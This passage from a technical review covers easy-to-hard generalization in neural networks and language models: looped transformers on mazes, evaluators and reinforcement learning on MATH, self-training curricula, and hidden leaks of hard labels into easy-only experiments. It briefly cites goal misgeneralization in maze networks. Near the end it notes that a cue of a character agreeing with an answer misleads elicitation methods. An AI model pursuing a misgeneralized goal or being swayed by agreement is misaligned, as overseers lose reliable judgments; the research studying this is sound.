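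Larger problems may also contain tokens that a transformer was never trained on. In the mazes used in *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), every cell has its own token, so a larger grid would include unfamiliar ones. The researchers therefore kept the grid at 8×8 and increased the number of cells in the maze. Transformers trained on one maze task still failed beyond the training range, but adding a related task to the training let them go well beyond it. The networks of Bansal and colleagues avoid the problem because they treat every pixel in the same way.

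### Looped transformers and newer maze networks

Many recent studies use looped transformers, which, like the maze networks, run one block of layers repeatedly. *Inside the Loop* (2026) tests them on following a chain of links from one item to the next. Under identical training, looped models learned the task, but ordinary transformers with eight times as many parameters did not. In most runs, a looped model advanced about one link per pass through the block. Ordinary transformers could learn the task with a lower learning rate or with labels for their intermediate layers, so the loop seems to affect which solution training finds more than which solutions are possible.

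In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to follow a small table of rules given in the input, applying one rule per input symbol. The curriculum grew from sequences of length 1 to length 32, all with labels. Two versions of the training gave 83 and 93 percent accuracy on sequences of length 64, which never had labels in training. The experiment combines a curriculum with easy-only training, and these accuracies measure transfer to longer sequences, not the benefit of ordering the training from short to long.

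Overthinking also occurred in these models. When training checked only the last answer after a fixed number of passes, accuracy on length-32 sequences was 100 percent after 32 passes but 22 percent after 64. Checking one randomly chosen position per example instead raised accuracy after 64 passes to 99.8 percent. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a model trained to work out which points in a network are connected. After training with three passes on chains of four points, it solved chains of 16 points with six passes but failed with more or fewer. Using such a model on large problems therefore requires knowing when to stop it.

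The 2022 maze results also proved less dependable than they looked. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) retrained the recall network on 9×9 mazes. With standard training, it solved more than 99 percent of 13×13 mazes in every run, but on 31×31 mazes one run solved nearly all and another leveled off at about 48 percent. With progressive loss added, the networks solved 75 percent of the 31×31 mazes on average, well below the 97 percent that Bansal and colleagues reported for much larger mazes. Incomplete training can't explain the difference, since these networks also solved about 99 percent of the 13×13 mazes.

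Their own method reached 99.9 percent on 31×31 mazes. It adds random noise to the correct answers and trains a second network to distinguish the model's outputs from these softened answers. A simpler kind of softening, which gives a little probability to wrong answers, reached 98.2 percent. All of these versions had labels only for 9×9 mazes, so the improvement came from how training used the easy labels. A developer probably could not have picked the best run using small mazes alone. A program can check a proposed path through a maze, but many problems that people can't label have no such check.

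Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, found that more diverse training data fixed some of the failures but did not improve extrapolation. They see this as a case of goal misgeneralization, where a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

People can sometimes help a model solve a large problem by dividing it up. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) trained a model on 39×39 mazes to output routes of up to 100 steps. For longer routes, the researchers moved the starting point to the end of the predicted route and ran the model again. Accuracy was nearly perfect for routes of any length in 39×39 mazes, but declined on 99×99 mazes.

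### Problems that are hard for other reasons

In the clearest successes, the small problems contained every case of a simple rule, and the network's design was well suited to applying that rule repeatedly. The network also had to run long enough without accumulating errors. Many hard problems do not meet these conditions.

Tran and colleagues studied Sudoku, a problem that requires search. They trained a small recurrent network on puzzles with 20 percent of the cells hidden, then tested it on puzzles of the same size with more cells hidden. Accuracy was 95.5 percent with 30 percent hidden, 78.1 percent with 40 percent hidden and 32.3 percent with half hidden. Doubling the computation raised accuracy on the half-hidden puzzles only to 32.6 percent. Tran and colleagues suggest that such networks lack a way to try a possibility, check it and go back. Their own training method helped a little,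 but networks trained with it still solved fewer than 40 percent of the half-hidden puzzles.

*OMEGA* also tested problems that need a new combination of skills or a different approach, again with a pretrained model. In one example, the model is trained to find the greatest common divisor of two integers and the roots of a polynomial, then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training improved the separate skills, but the improvement rarely carried over to problems that combined them. When the test required an unfamiliar strategy, accuracy usually stayed near zero.

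Harder labels do not always help a model that fails on hard problems. On the greatest common divisor of integers, the model in *OMEGA* solved 3 percent of level-5 problems before training, and still solved 3 percent after training on levels 1 and 2 and after training on levels 1 to 4. Since adding levels 3 and 4 did not help, the obstacle may have been the model or the training method.

Hard problems can also require knowledge that easy ones don't teach. A network trained on equations such as 3x + 5 = 20 could learn to solve longer equations by repeating the same steps, but repetition wouldn't teach it what *i* means in x² + 2x = i, or how to take the square root of a complex number. Pretraining can supply such knowledge, but a good score then depends on what the pretraining text contained. The maze and string experiments don't test whether training on easy labels can get a model to use that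 knowledge.

These results are most relevant to problems that people find hard only because they are long, such as tracing a program through millions of simple steps. But in the successful experiments, the researchers already knew a method that works at every size, so they could choose a suitable network and use the method to label the large test problems. When nobody knows such a method, researchers have to guess what the correct rule looks like when they choose a network.

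## Experiments with hard questions but no human answers to them

Developers can often collect hard questions that nobody can answer and still train a model on them. The model attempts each question, and then the same model or another one selects which attempts to train on. A *pseudolabel* is an answer that a model supplies in place of a human label. The training is still easy-only because no hard problem comes with a human label. But the maze and string networks trained only on small problems, while these models also train on hard ones, and every wrong pseudolabel trains them toward a wrong answer.

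### Fine-tuning on the easy levels of MATH

Sun and colleagues used Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. Because the worked solutions in MATH skip many steps, the researchers trained on solutions written by other models. One set, PRM800K, came from a version of GPT-4, and the other, MetaMath, from ChatGPT. They first fine-tuned Llemma in the ordinary way, without using the hard questions. The table shows the percentage of 500 test problems that each model solved with a single answer.

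| Model size | Solutions | Trained on levels 1–5 | Trained on levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | PRM800K | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| 7 billion | MetaMath | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| 34 billion | PRM800K | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| 34 billion | MetaMath | 35.4 | 32.2 |

Leaving out the hard solutions lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3.2 points. But these scores cover all five levels, and nearly half of the test problems are easy, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy fell on the hard ones. Another comparison, for the smaller model with MetaMath solutions, scores easy and hard problems separately. The model trained on all levels did better on easy problems than the one trained without the hard solutions (51.7 percent against 44.1) but slightly worse on hard problems (13.7 percent against 14.9). In that case, the hard solutions don't seem to have helped on hard problems.

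### Evaluators trained on easy problems

Sun and colleagues' main idea is that the ability to check solutions may carry over to hard problems better than the ability to write solutions. They trained several kinds of evaluator, all on problems from levels 1 to 3. An outcome evaluator learns from complete solutions labeled right or wrong by their final answer. A step-level evaluator, or process reward model, learns to judge each line. People had marked the individual steps in PRM800K, while an automatic method based on final answers marked those in MetaMath. Sun and colleagues also trained an evaluator on both outcome and step labels, which did best with PRM800K but was not significantly better than the others with MetaMath.

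Step-level checking has an advantage if hard solutions consist mostly of steps that also occur in easy ones. In the competition problem x² + 2x = i, the first step might be to rewrite the equation as (x + 1)² = 1 + i. An evaluator trained on school algebra could probably check this step. The next step, taking the square root of 1 + i, has no counterpart in school algebra.

An evaluator can improve answers without further training for the model that writes them. The model writes many solutions to the same problem. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, while weighted voting adds up the evaluator's scores for each answer and picks the one with the highest total. Suppose three solutions end in 12 and have scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and two end in 15 and have scores of 0.6 and 0.7. Majority voting picks 12, but weighted voting picks 15, by 1.3 to 0.4. When the evaluator scored individual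 steps, Sun and colleagues multiplied those scores to get the solution's score, so a single bad step could make it low.

Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, by a wider margin on the hard problems. The 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5 percent on the whole test with 1,024 solutions per problem. Easy-only models of that size had reached at most 46.0 percent with majority voting over 256 solutions. A 7-billion-parameter evaluator also improved the larger model's answers.

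Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than the models that write solutions. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured how much each evaluator improved the final answers rather than how often its judgments were right. Majority voting also gets more of the hard problems wrong, which leaves more errors for an evaluator to correct.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with programming problems, training on introductory ones and testing on problems from job interviews and competitions. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 6.0 percent of the interview problems with one attempt, and 10.7 percent when an evaluator chose from 16 attempts. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 18.3 percent of these problems, which is the most any evaluator could have reached by choosing among them. The evaluator therefore often chose an incorrect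 program when a correct one was available.

*Generative Verifiers* (2024) tested a wider gap in difficulty. It trained an evaluator to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, using only grade-school mathematics, and then tested it on solutions to MATH problems. The evaluator beat majority voting and used sampled solutions 6.4 times as efficiently as evaluators that output only a score.

### Reinforcement learning without hard answers

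Weighted voting uses the hard questions only at test time. Sun and colleagues also used their step-level evaluator in training, as the source of reward. They trained with PPO, which, like GRPO, makes highly rewarded solutions more likely. On easy questions the reward could include a check of the final answer, but on hard questions it came only from the evaluator. They also used DPO, which trains the model on pairs of solutions, one better and one worse. The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model.

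| Solutions | Further training | Easy test problems | Hard test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | None | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| PRM800K | PPO, easy questions, no evaluator | 42.0 | 14.1 |
| PRM800K | PPO, all questions, evaluator | 45.4 | 14.9 |
| PRM800K | PPO, all questions, true answers to all | 42.0 | 10.7 |
| MetaMath | None | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| MetaMath | PPO, easy questions, no evaluator | 50.8 | 15.3 |
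| MetaMath | PPO, all questions, evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| MetaMath | PPO, all questions, true answers to all | 50.8 | 13.4 |
| MetaMath | DPO, easy questions, evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| MetaMath | DPO, all questions, evaluator | 49.6 | 10.7 |
| MetaMath | DPO, all questions, true answers to all | 47.9 | 12.2 |

The best models scored 34.0 percent on the full test, slightly above the 33.0 percent of an earlier model trained on all five levels. Sun and colleagues present this as a success for easy-to-hard evaluation, but most of the improvement is on easy problems. The percentages imply that 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the rise from 15.3 to 16.0 percent is two more problems solved. The corresponding rise with PRM800K is also two problems. Both comparisons add the evaluator and the hard questions at the same time, so they can't show which one helped.

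Only the DPO runs isolate the effect of the hard questions. Adding them, with pseudolabels from the evaluator, lowered hard accuracy from 16.0 percent to 10.7, or from 42 problems to 28. The model had solved 39 before any reinforcement learning. Wrong pseudolabels may have caused this drop, but hard accuracy was also low, at 12.2 percent, when DPO had the true answers. The rule for forming pairs makes the result harder to interpret. Two solutions formed a pair only if their scores differed by more than 1, where the score was the evaluator's mark, between 0 and 1, plus 1 for a correct final answer. Without an answer to check, scores on hard questions could differ by at most 1, so Sun and colleagues presumably used a different rule for them.

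True answers to the hard questions didn't help PPO either. With both sets of solutions, accuracy on hard problems ended up lower than it started, so these runs are a poor estimate of the best accuracy that training with hard labels could reach. The runs may also have been too few and too noisy for a firm ranking. Sun and colleagues chose which version of each model to test by its accuracy on validation problems from all five levels.

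In a newer experiment, practice on less checkable problems did help. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) divides problems by how easily a program can verify their answers, which isn't the same as how difficult they are for people. With a language model as judge, training on hard-to-verify problems gave 43.4 percent accuracy, compared with 41.2 percent for easy-to-verify ones. The judge had no reference answers in the hard-to-verify run. With a rule-based checker, training on hard-to-verify problems gave lower accuracy than training on easy-to-verify ones, 35.7 percent compared with 39.6, which the paper attributes to less accurate rewards on the hard-to-verify problems. The value of extra questions thus seems to depend on how well the evaluator can judge the answers.

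### Raising the difficulty one step at a time

Sun and colleagues' evaluators went straight from level 3 to levels 4 and 5. A model is more likely to produce correct pseudolabels if the next questions are only slightly harder than those it has already learned. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, built a training loop on this idea. It starts with a model trained on labeled problems up to some level of difficulty, then repeats four steps:

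1. Label: the current model answers questions slightly harder than any it has trained on.
2. Filter: a simple rule discards answers that are probably wrong.
3. Retrain: the model trains on the original labels and all the pseudolabels kept so far.
4. Step up: the difficulty rises, and the retrained model labels the next set of questions.

In one experiment, a transformer with 14 million parameters learned to add numbers written backwards, so that it could begin with the last digit as people do on paper. It first trained on 2 million labeled sums of up to 16 digits. Each later round added 50,000 sums one digit longer, using the model's own answers as labels. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. In another experiment, a model first trained on labeled strings of up to 10 digits learned to copy strings of more than 120 digits after about 100 rounds.

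Lee and colleagues did this without changing the transformer's architecture, because their method only needs the model to transfer to problems one digit longer in each round. But the answers at each length have to be nearly perfect, since errors compound over rounds. Losing 1 percent of the remaining accuracy in each of the 84 rounds from 16 digits to 100 would leave 43 percent of the original accuracy.

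Training without a filter worked for reverse addition and copying. It failed for multiplication and for finding the shortest path through a maze because errors accumulated, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. Two filters that need no correct answers prevented this, one based on output length and the other on a majority vote among predictions. But a majority vote cannot remove a mistake that most predictions share, so it might work less well where models are consistently wrong.

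The loop also needs a way to rank unanswered questions by difficulty, with small enough gaps between levels. Sums can be ranked this way by their number of digits. Unsolved research questions have no obvious equivalent, and there may be nothing of intermediate difficulty between a question people can answer and one they can't.

### How pseudolabel errors grow

Kumar, Ma and Liang studied the same kind of loop mathematically, for data that changes over time rather than in difficulty. Their paper, *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020), assumes labeled data from a starting point and unlabeled data from every later stage. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes each round as

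h_t = the rule f that minimizes Σ ℓ(f(x), h_{t−1}(x))

where the sum runs over the unlabeled inputs x of stage t, and ℓ is the loss. The previous rule, h_{t−1}, takes the place of the correct answers. Only the first rule, h₀, comes from real labels.

An example shows why the intermediate stages matter. Suppose a classifier separates two groups of points on a line, with group A at 0, group B at 10 and the boundary halfway between them at 5. Both groups then move 4 to the right, to 4 and 14. The old boundary still labels them correctly, and retraining on those pseudolabels moves it to the new halfway point, 9. When the groups move again, to 8 and 18, the boundary at 9 still separates them. If the classifier skipped the middle stage, the boundary at 5 would put both groups in B, and retraining on those pseudolabels could not correct the mistake.

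Retraining must also favor a boundary far from both groups. After the first move, the boundary at 5 already fits its own pseudolabels perfectly, so a learner without this preference could leave it there and fail at the next stage. Kumar and colleagues create the preference with regularization, which limits the size of the model's weights, and show that regularization is necessary even with unlimited data.

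In one test of the method, a classifier had to identify the gender of high school seniors from their photographs. It was trained on 2,000 labeled photographs from 1905 to 1935 and tested on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Without further training, it was 75 percent accurate on the later photographs. Training directly on its own pseudolabels for these photographs raised accuracy to 77 percent, while training gradually on 14,000 unlabeled photographs from the years between raised it to 84 percent. Without regularization, the gradual method reached only 77 percent.

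Kumar and colleagues prove a limit on how fast errors can grow. They assume that some linear classifier does well at every stage, that the proportions of the two classes stay the same, and that no point moves farther between stages than the margin the classifier keeps from the data. With unlimited unlabeled data, the loss after T rounds is then at most

β^(T+1) × starting loss, where β = 2 / (1 − shift/margin)

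The loss here is always at least as large as the error rate. Since β is at least 2 however small the shifts are, the upper bound on a starting loss of 0.1 percent grows to at best 6.4 percent after five rounds, and after ten there is no guarantee. Kumar and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows exponentially. But a classifier that starts with no errors and a sufficient margin keeps making none if the classes can be perfectly separated at every stage and the unlabeled data is unlimited. These are worst-case results for simple classifiers, and much longer sequences of rounds succeeded in the addition experiment.

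A curriculum can introduce hard examples by gradually increasing their share of the training data, but this may not work when the hard examples have no labels. Kumar and colleagues tried it with unlabeled target images and found that gradual self-training did not help. Although the mixture changed slowly, each new image was as far from the labeled data as it would have been in a single jump. That distance does not make real labels wrong, but it can make pseudolabels wrong, so a curriculum that uses pseudolabels needs questions that are themselves of intermediate difficulty.

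### A theory that assumes a perfect checker

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyze a training loop with an error-free external verifier. In each round, the model answers n questions, the verifier marks every answer right or wrong, and the model trains on its right answers. The verifier's marks are labels, supplied at every level of difficulty, though Liu, Dong and colleagues describe the loop as free of supervision because the model writes its own solutions. Their result therefore applies when a person or program can check hard answers.

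The theory explains how improvement can feed on itself. If x is the model's current accuracy, it produces about nx correct solutions to train on. Leaving out a small correction for sampling, Liu and colleagues show that with high probability

accuracy after the next round ≥ 1 − γ − K/√(nx)

Here γ is a small share of questions on which the model may be exceptionally weak. On all other questions, its chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of its average accuracy. K depends on that fraction and on the number of different models training could produce, which the theory assumes is finite.

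Suppose n is 1,000, γ is 0.05 and K is 10. If a model starts at 20 percent accuracy, its guaranteed accuracy rises to 24 percent after one round, then to 31 and 38, and levels off just above 50. If it starts at 15 percent, the guarantee falls to 13 percent because there are too few correct solutions. The theory thus predicts steady improvement, up to a limit, only on tasks of moderate difficulty.

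Liu and colleagues compare two schedules with the same number of questions per round. One uses an even mixture of all difficulty levels in every round, and the other moves up a level each round. They assume that every model reached in training has a lower success rate at each higher level, and that the ratio of its success rates on neighboring levels stays within fixed bounds. Under these assumptions, the easy-to-hard schedule has the better performance guarantee if the gaps between levels are moderate and each round has enough questions. Both guarantees are only lower limits, so the easy-to-hard schedule may not actually perform better.

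Their experiments mostly fit these predictions. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on ten types of mathematics problem, each with easy, medium and hard versions, and tested it on a mixture of the three. Training strictly from easy to hard gave results between 10.6 points better and 6.6 points worse than the even mixture. For nine of the ten types, a partial ordering that included some problems of every level in each round did best, with gains of up to 17.1 points. Liu and colleagues had left out types on which the schedule made less than a point of difference, so these effects are not typical.

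Even so, some of the effects are much larger than in most experiments with fixed solutions, where shuffling and sorting often gave nearly the same result. As in GRPO, the likely reason is that a model trained on hard questions too early produces few correct solutions to learn from.

### When a model checks its own answers

Without an external verifier, the order can also affect whether the pseudolabels are correct. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* with Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each person in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. For example, A says that B is a knave, and B says that both of them are knights. If A were a knave, B would be a knight who lied, which is impossible, so A is the knight and B is the knave. Harder puzzles have more people. Two people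 allow 4 combinations of knights and knaves, and eight allow 256. A program can check every answer.

Qi and colleagues mainly used Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, both to solve the puzzles and to judge the solutions. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. In the standard setting, a solution counted as right if the model approved it in at least 60 percent of the judgments and as wrong if the model rejected it in at least 60 percent. The researchers discarded the rest and trained the model with DPO to prefer the approved solutions. Even the smallest puzzles had no true labels in these runs, so the model had less help than in ordinary easy-only training. Other runs used true labels instead of the model's judgments. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, by number of people in the puzzle.

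| Source of judgments and size of training puzzles | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Model, 2–3 people, one round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Model, 2–3 people, three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Model, 2–5 people mixed | 72.9 | 46.1 | 16.7 | 41.1 |
| Model, 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| True, 2–3 people | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
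| True, 2–5 people mixed | 80.9 | 54.4 | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| True, 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

No run trained on puzzles with six to eight people, so that column measures transfer to larger puzzles even for the curricula. The self-labeled curriculum doubled accuracy on these puzzles, from 10.3 to 20.6 percent. But three rounds of training on only the smallest puzzles reached 19.7 percent, so practice on puzzles with four or five people added little. The same curriculum with true judgments reached 28.2 percent.

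Self-training also seems to have made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve many new ones. After three rounds on the smallest puzzles, single-attempt accuracy had risen by 13 points, but the share of puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts had risen only from 78.0 to 78.8 percent.

The quality of the model's judgments appears to be a major limit. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, Gemma 3 4B approved 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the incorrect ones, which is little better than chance. After one round of self-training, it approved 31 correct solutions and 9 incorrect ones.

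These figures allow a rough estimate of how the order affects label quality, assuming the model's judgments are equally accurate on puzzles with four or five people. Before any training, the model solves 31 percent of these puzzles, and about 36 percent of the solutions it approves would be correct. After a round of training on the smallest puzzles, it solves 45 percent and judges better, so about 74 percent of the solutions it approves would be correct. Starting with the small puzzles would therefore roughly double the share of correct pseudolabels on the larger ones.

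This possibility separates the regime from the other two. In an ordinary curriculum, people supply the labels, which are the same in any order. Easy-only training without hard questions has no labels on hard problems that the order could affect. When a model supplies the labels, changing the order of the questions can change those labels, and therefore what the model learns from the same questions.

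Qi and colleagues suggest that starting with simpler puzzles gives the model more reliable judgments early on. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it. The curriculum beat the mixture by 3.7 points with self-labeling and by 4.5 with true judgments, which contain no errors, so better labels can't be the whole explanation. The mixed runs also appear to have had only one round of solving and judging, while the curricula had two. Two rounds on the smallest puzzles alone gave 43.3 percent, close to the curriculum's 44.8.

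The results also depended on the threshold, the share of judgments required to approve or reject a solution. The figures above use the best threshold for each self-labeled run. With a threshold of 60 percent throughout, the curriculum led by 7.9 points. When the curriculum's second stage and the mixture both used 80 percent, the mixture led by 1 point.

Larger models got closer to the results obtained with true judgments. In a variant where the model criticizes its solutions and then revises them, Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8 percent after training on puzzles with two or three people, compared with 53.6 percent with true judgments. The 1-billion-parameter version gained almost nothing from self-training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a single revision corrected 27 of 100 solutions but made 12 correct ones wrong.

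Self-training on broader mathematics problems brought smaller gains. Gemma 3 4B's score rose from 75.8 to 77.4 percent on a 500-problem subset of MATH. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably tell plausible but flawed reasoning from correct reasoning, though the training problems had no automatically checkable answers that could confirm this.

Another set of runs comes closest to the situation where people can label only the easy problems. The model trained with true judgments on puzzles with two or three people, then with its own judgments on puzzles with four or five. Depending on the threshold, overall accuracy ended between 45.4 and 48.0 percent, compared with 46.6 percent after the first stage alone. On puzzles with six to eight people, it ended between 19.2 and 22.9 percent, compared with 21.4. Training on the unlabeled questions made little difference, whereas using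 true judgments in the second stage raised overall accuracy to 53.3 percent.

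## Where hard labels enter experiments described as easy-only

An easy-only run never trains the model on hard labels, but the researchers usually have the hard answers because they need them to grade the test. Those answers can still influence the model, for example if the researchers use them to decide when to stop training or which problems count as easy. Hard answers can also reach a model through its pretraining text or solutions that another model wrote. None of this makes the experiment a curriculum, but it can give the model help that a developer without hard labels could not provide.

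### Choosing a checkpoint

Sun and colleagues set aside 500 MATH problems from all five levels for validation. They trained models with reinforcement learning for up to five rounds for DPO and 500 steps for PPO, and used accuracy on these problems to decide when to stop and which checkpoint, or saved version, of each model was best. Slightly more than half of MATH is at levels 4 and 5, so roughly 270 of the validation problems were probably hard.

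Using hard labels for validation is much weaker supervision than training on them, which can adjust billions of parameters to fit the hard answers. Validation only selects among models that already exist. Choosing one of five checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, which is far too little to teach a model how to take the square root of a complex number.

A few bits of information from hard labels can still make a large difference. Suppose two networks train on the easy three-bit strings and fit them perfectly, but one learns OR and the other learns XOR. Choosing between them at random would give an average accuracy of 62.5 percent on the hard strings. A single hard label, 011 → 0, is enough to identify the XOR network, which scores 100 percent, although neither network trained on a hard string.

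Because Sun and colleagues kept their validation and test problems separate, the test score fairly measures the checkpoint they chose. But a developer without hard labels might have chosen a worse checkpoint, so the score can overstate what that developer would achieve.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) measured this advantage for image classifiers trained on several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and tested on a domain left out of training. They call selection with labels from the test domain "oracle" selection, and they do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark. They limited it to 20 settings per method, checked each setting only once, and did not use the labels to choose when to stop training. Even with these limits, oracle selection raised the average accuracy of ordinary training across seven datasets from 67.0 to 68.9 percent.

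Oracle selection also changed which method scored higher. Invariant risk minimization, which trains a model to use features that work the same way in every domain, scored 66.0 percent with ordinary validation, a point below ordinary training. With oracle selection it scored 69.2 percent, slightly above ordinary training. Most of its gain came from a dataset of colored digits in which color is an unreliable clue to the label, where accuracy rose from 51.8 to 70.2 percent.

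Sun and colleagues used the same selection rule for all their reinforcement-learning runs, so comparisons among those runs are fair in this respect. The comparison with the fine-tuned starting models is less reliable, because those models trained for a fixed three passes through the data. With the MetaMath solutions, the best runs solved only three more hard test problems than the starting models, and a lucky stopping point could explain that.

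Selecting a model on easy problems keeps hard labels out of the experiment but may pick the wrong model. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high accuracy on the training domains often do poorly on the test domain. One compromise would be to train on levels 1 and 2, choose the settings that work best on level 3, and then retrain on all three levels. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one training domain in this way, ordinary training averaged 63.8 percent accuracy, worse than with ordinary validation. This method might work better with difficulty levels, since the step from level 2 to level 3 may resemble the step from level 3 to level 4.

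Researchers who select models using the answers to hard problems can at least show how much this affects their results. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activities from sensor data, relies mainly on validation within the training domains but also uses oracle selection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test domains, because one selected model is less likely to suit all of them by chance.

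### Choosing other settings

Answers to hard questions can guide other decisions in the same way. Hase and colleagues limited written answers to 100 tokens on StrategyQA and 300 on GSM8K. They chose these limits by checking performance on the hard test questions, to give the model room to finish. The limits were the same for prompts with easy and hard examples, so they probably had little effect on SGR.

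Sun and colleagues compared seven ways of combining an evaluator's step scores into one score per solution. They chose the product for weighted voting and the minimum for picking a single best solution, because those generally worked well. If the comparison included hard problems, the answers to those problems influenced the choice.

### Hard answers in the pretraining text

Hase and colleagues could not verify that their test questions were absent from the models' training data, so they could not rule out that the models were reciting memorized answers. They think one model, Qwen-72B, had probably trained on StrategyQA data with written reasoning. With solved examples in the prompt, it scored about 85 percent on hard StrategyQA questions, while Llama-2-70b and Mixtral stayed below 70.

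Contamination inflates SGR when a model needs to see a familiar format before it recites memorized answers. If it recites them whatever the prompt, its untrained baseline rises along with its other scores, and SGR is not necessarily inflated. Suppose an untrained model scores 40 percent, learns nothing from easy examples, and gains 4 points from what it learns from hard ones. Suppose also that solved examples of either kind prompt it to recite answers to another 10 percent of the questions. It then scores 40 percent untrained, 50 percent with easy examples and 54 percent with hard ones, so SGR is 10/14, or 71 percent, with no generalization from easy to hard.

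Something like this may have happened with Qwen, because only the solved examples included written reasoning, and Qwen had apparently seen the StrategyQA data in that format. Its scores with easy and hard examples were almost identical, so SGR is close to 100 percent.

For future work, Hase and colleagues recommend test sets that are private or newer than a model's pretraining data. A model cannot have memorized answers to questions that did not exist when its pretraining data was gathered, but once a test is published, later models may train on it.

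Generated problems offer similar protection against memorized answers, because a program can produce new names and numbers for every test. Memorization is therefore very unlikely to explain the large transfer effects that Mordig and colleagues found on such problems. *OMEGA* and the Knights and Knaves puzzles also use programs to generate problems, which protects them in the same way.

A model tested on new questions can still use what it learned from hard solutions during pretraining. Llama-2 could not have memorized the answers to a new college physics exam, but it had probably processed many other college problems with worked solutions. Success on the exam would show that easy examples can bring out that knowledge. It would be much weaker evidence about problems for which no one has ever written down a solution. Training from scratch removes exposure to both the exam answers and similar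 worked solutions, but it also removes everything else that pretraining provides.

### Difficulty scores that require the answer

Calculating some measures of difficulty requires knowing the correct answer. One is the loss-based measure of Hase and colleagues, and in most versions the models used to compute it had also trained on 5 to 900 labeled examples. All three image scores that Wu and colleagues considered also depend on the label, because they measure how well, how soon or how consistently networks classify an image correctly.

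Sorting questions by whether small models answer them correctly requires a label for every question. This is no problem in a curriculum, where every example has a label anyway. In easy-only training, though, the answers to hard questions then help decide which labels the model receives. A college physics question that small models happen to answer correctly would count as easy, and its label would go into the training set, even though a developer with labels only for school questions could not have included it.

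Sorting by loss also leaves the easy training set with unusually clean labels and the hard test set with more than its share of wrong ones. When the answer key is wrong, a good model will usually assign a low probability to the listed answer, so the question looks hard. Cleaner training labels would tend to raise the easy-only score, while wrong test labels would tend to lower every score, so the overall effect on SGR is difficult to predict.

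People can assign a question a school grade or count its words without knowing the answer, so these measures of difficulty don't require hard labels. But counting reasoning steps or measuring the answer's length requires an existing solution. Researchers can also ask a model which of two questions looks harder, as Burns and colleagues did with GPT-4.

### Solutions from a stronger model

Easy demonstrations can pass on what their author learned from solutions to hard problems. GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote the training solutions that Sun and colleagues call "simulated human demonstrations". The easy-only runs used only solutions to easy problems, but the two models' own training had no such limit, and their pretraining text may well have included competition problems at every level.

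Which model wrote the solutions seems to have mattered more than whether hard solutions were included. After easy-only fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 10 points higher with ChatGPT's solutions than with GPT-4's, whereas leaving out the hard solutions lowered scores by at most 3.2 points. The two collections differ in other ways too, since the ChatGPT set also covers the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model may learn only the format of the task from weaker solutions, but learn the principles for solving it from better ones. If so, the useful information came partly from ChatGPT's ability and not only from the easy answers.

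On-policy distillation depends even more on another model. Li and colleagues also trained one set of students on GSM8K questions and another on questions rated above 8 on a 1-to-9 difficulty scale. Their final average scores differed by less than 2 points, so question difficulty had little effect on what the students learned from the teacher model.

To rule this out, researchers could use solutions written by people or by a model that was itself trained only on easy problems. The second option is difficult with any pretrained model, because researchers would have to know what was in its pretraining text.

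### Tests on problems that people can label

Even an experiment that avoids all these leaks has to substitute problems that people can label for problems they can't. This probably makes the results look better than they would on the problems people can't label. A competition problem has a known, usually short solution, and somebody chose it because good students could find that solution in the time available. People have already tried the methods they know on many open research questions and failed.

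Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when some of these favorable conditions are missing. In a very simple form of easy-only training, they fitted a linear probe to statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge whether much harder statements were true. They compared this probe with methods that use no labels, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B.

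In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. When the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense of the solution usually lowered it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense, so methods are more likely to mistake it for truth.

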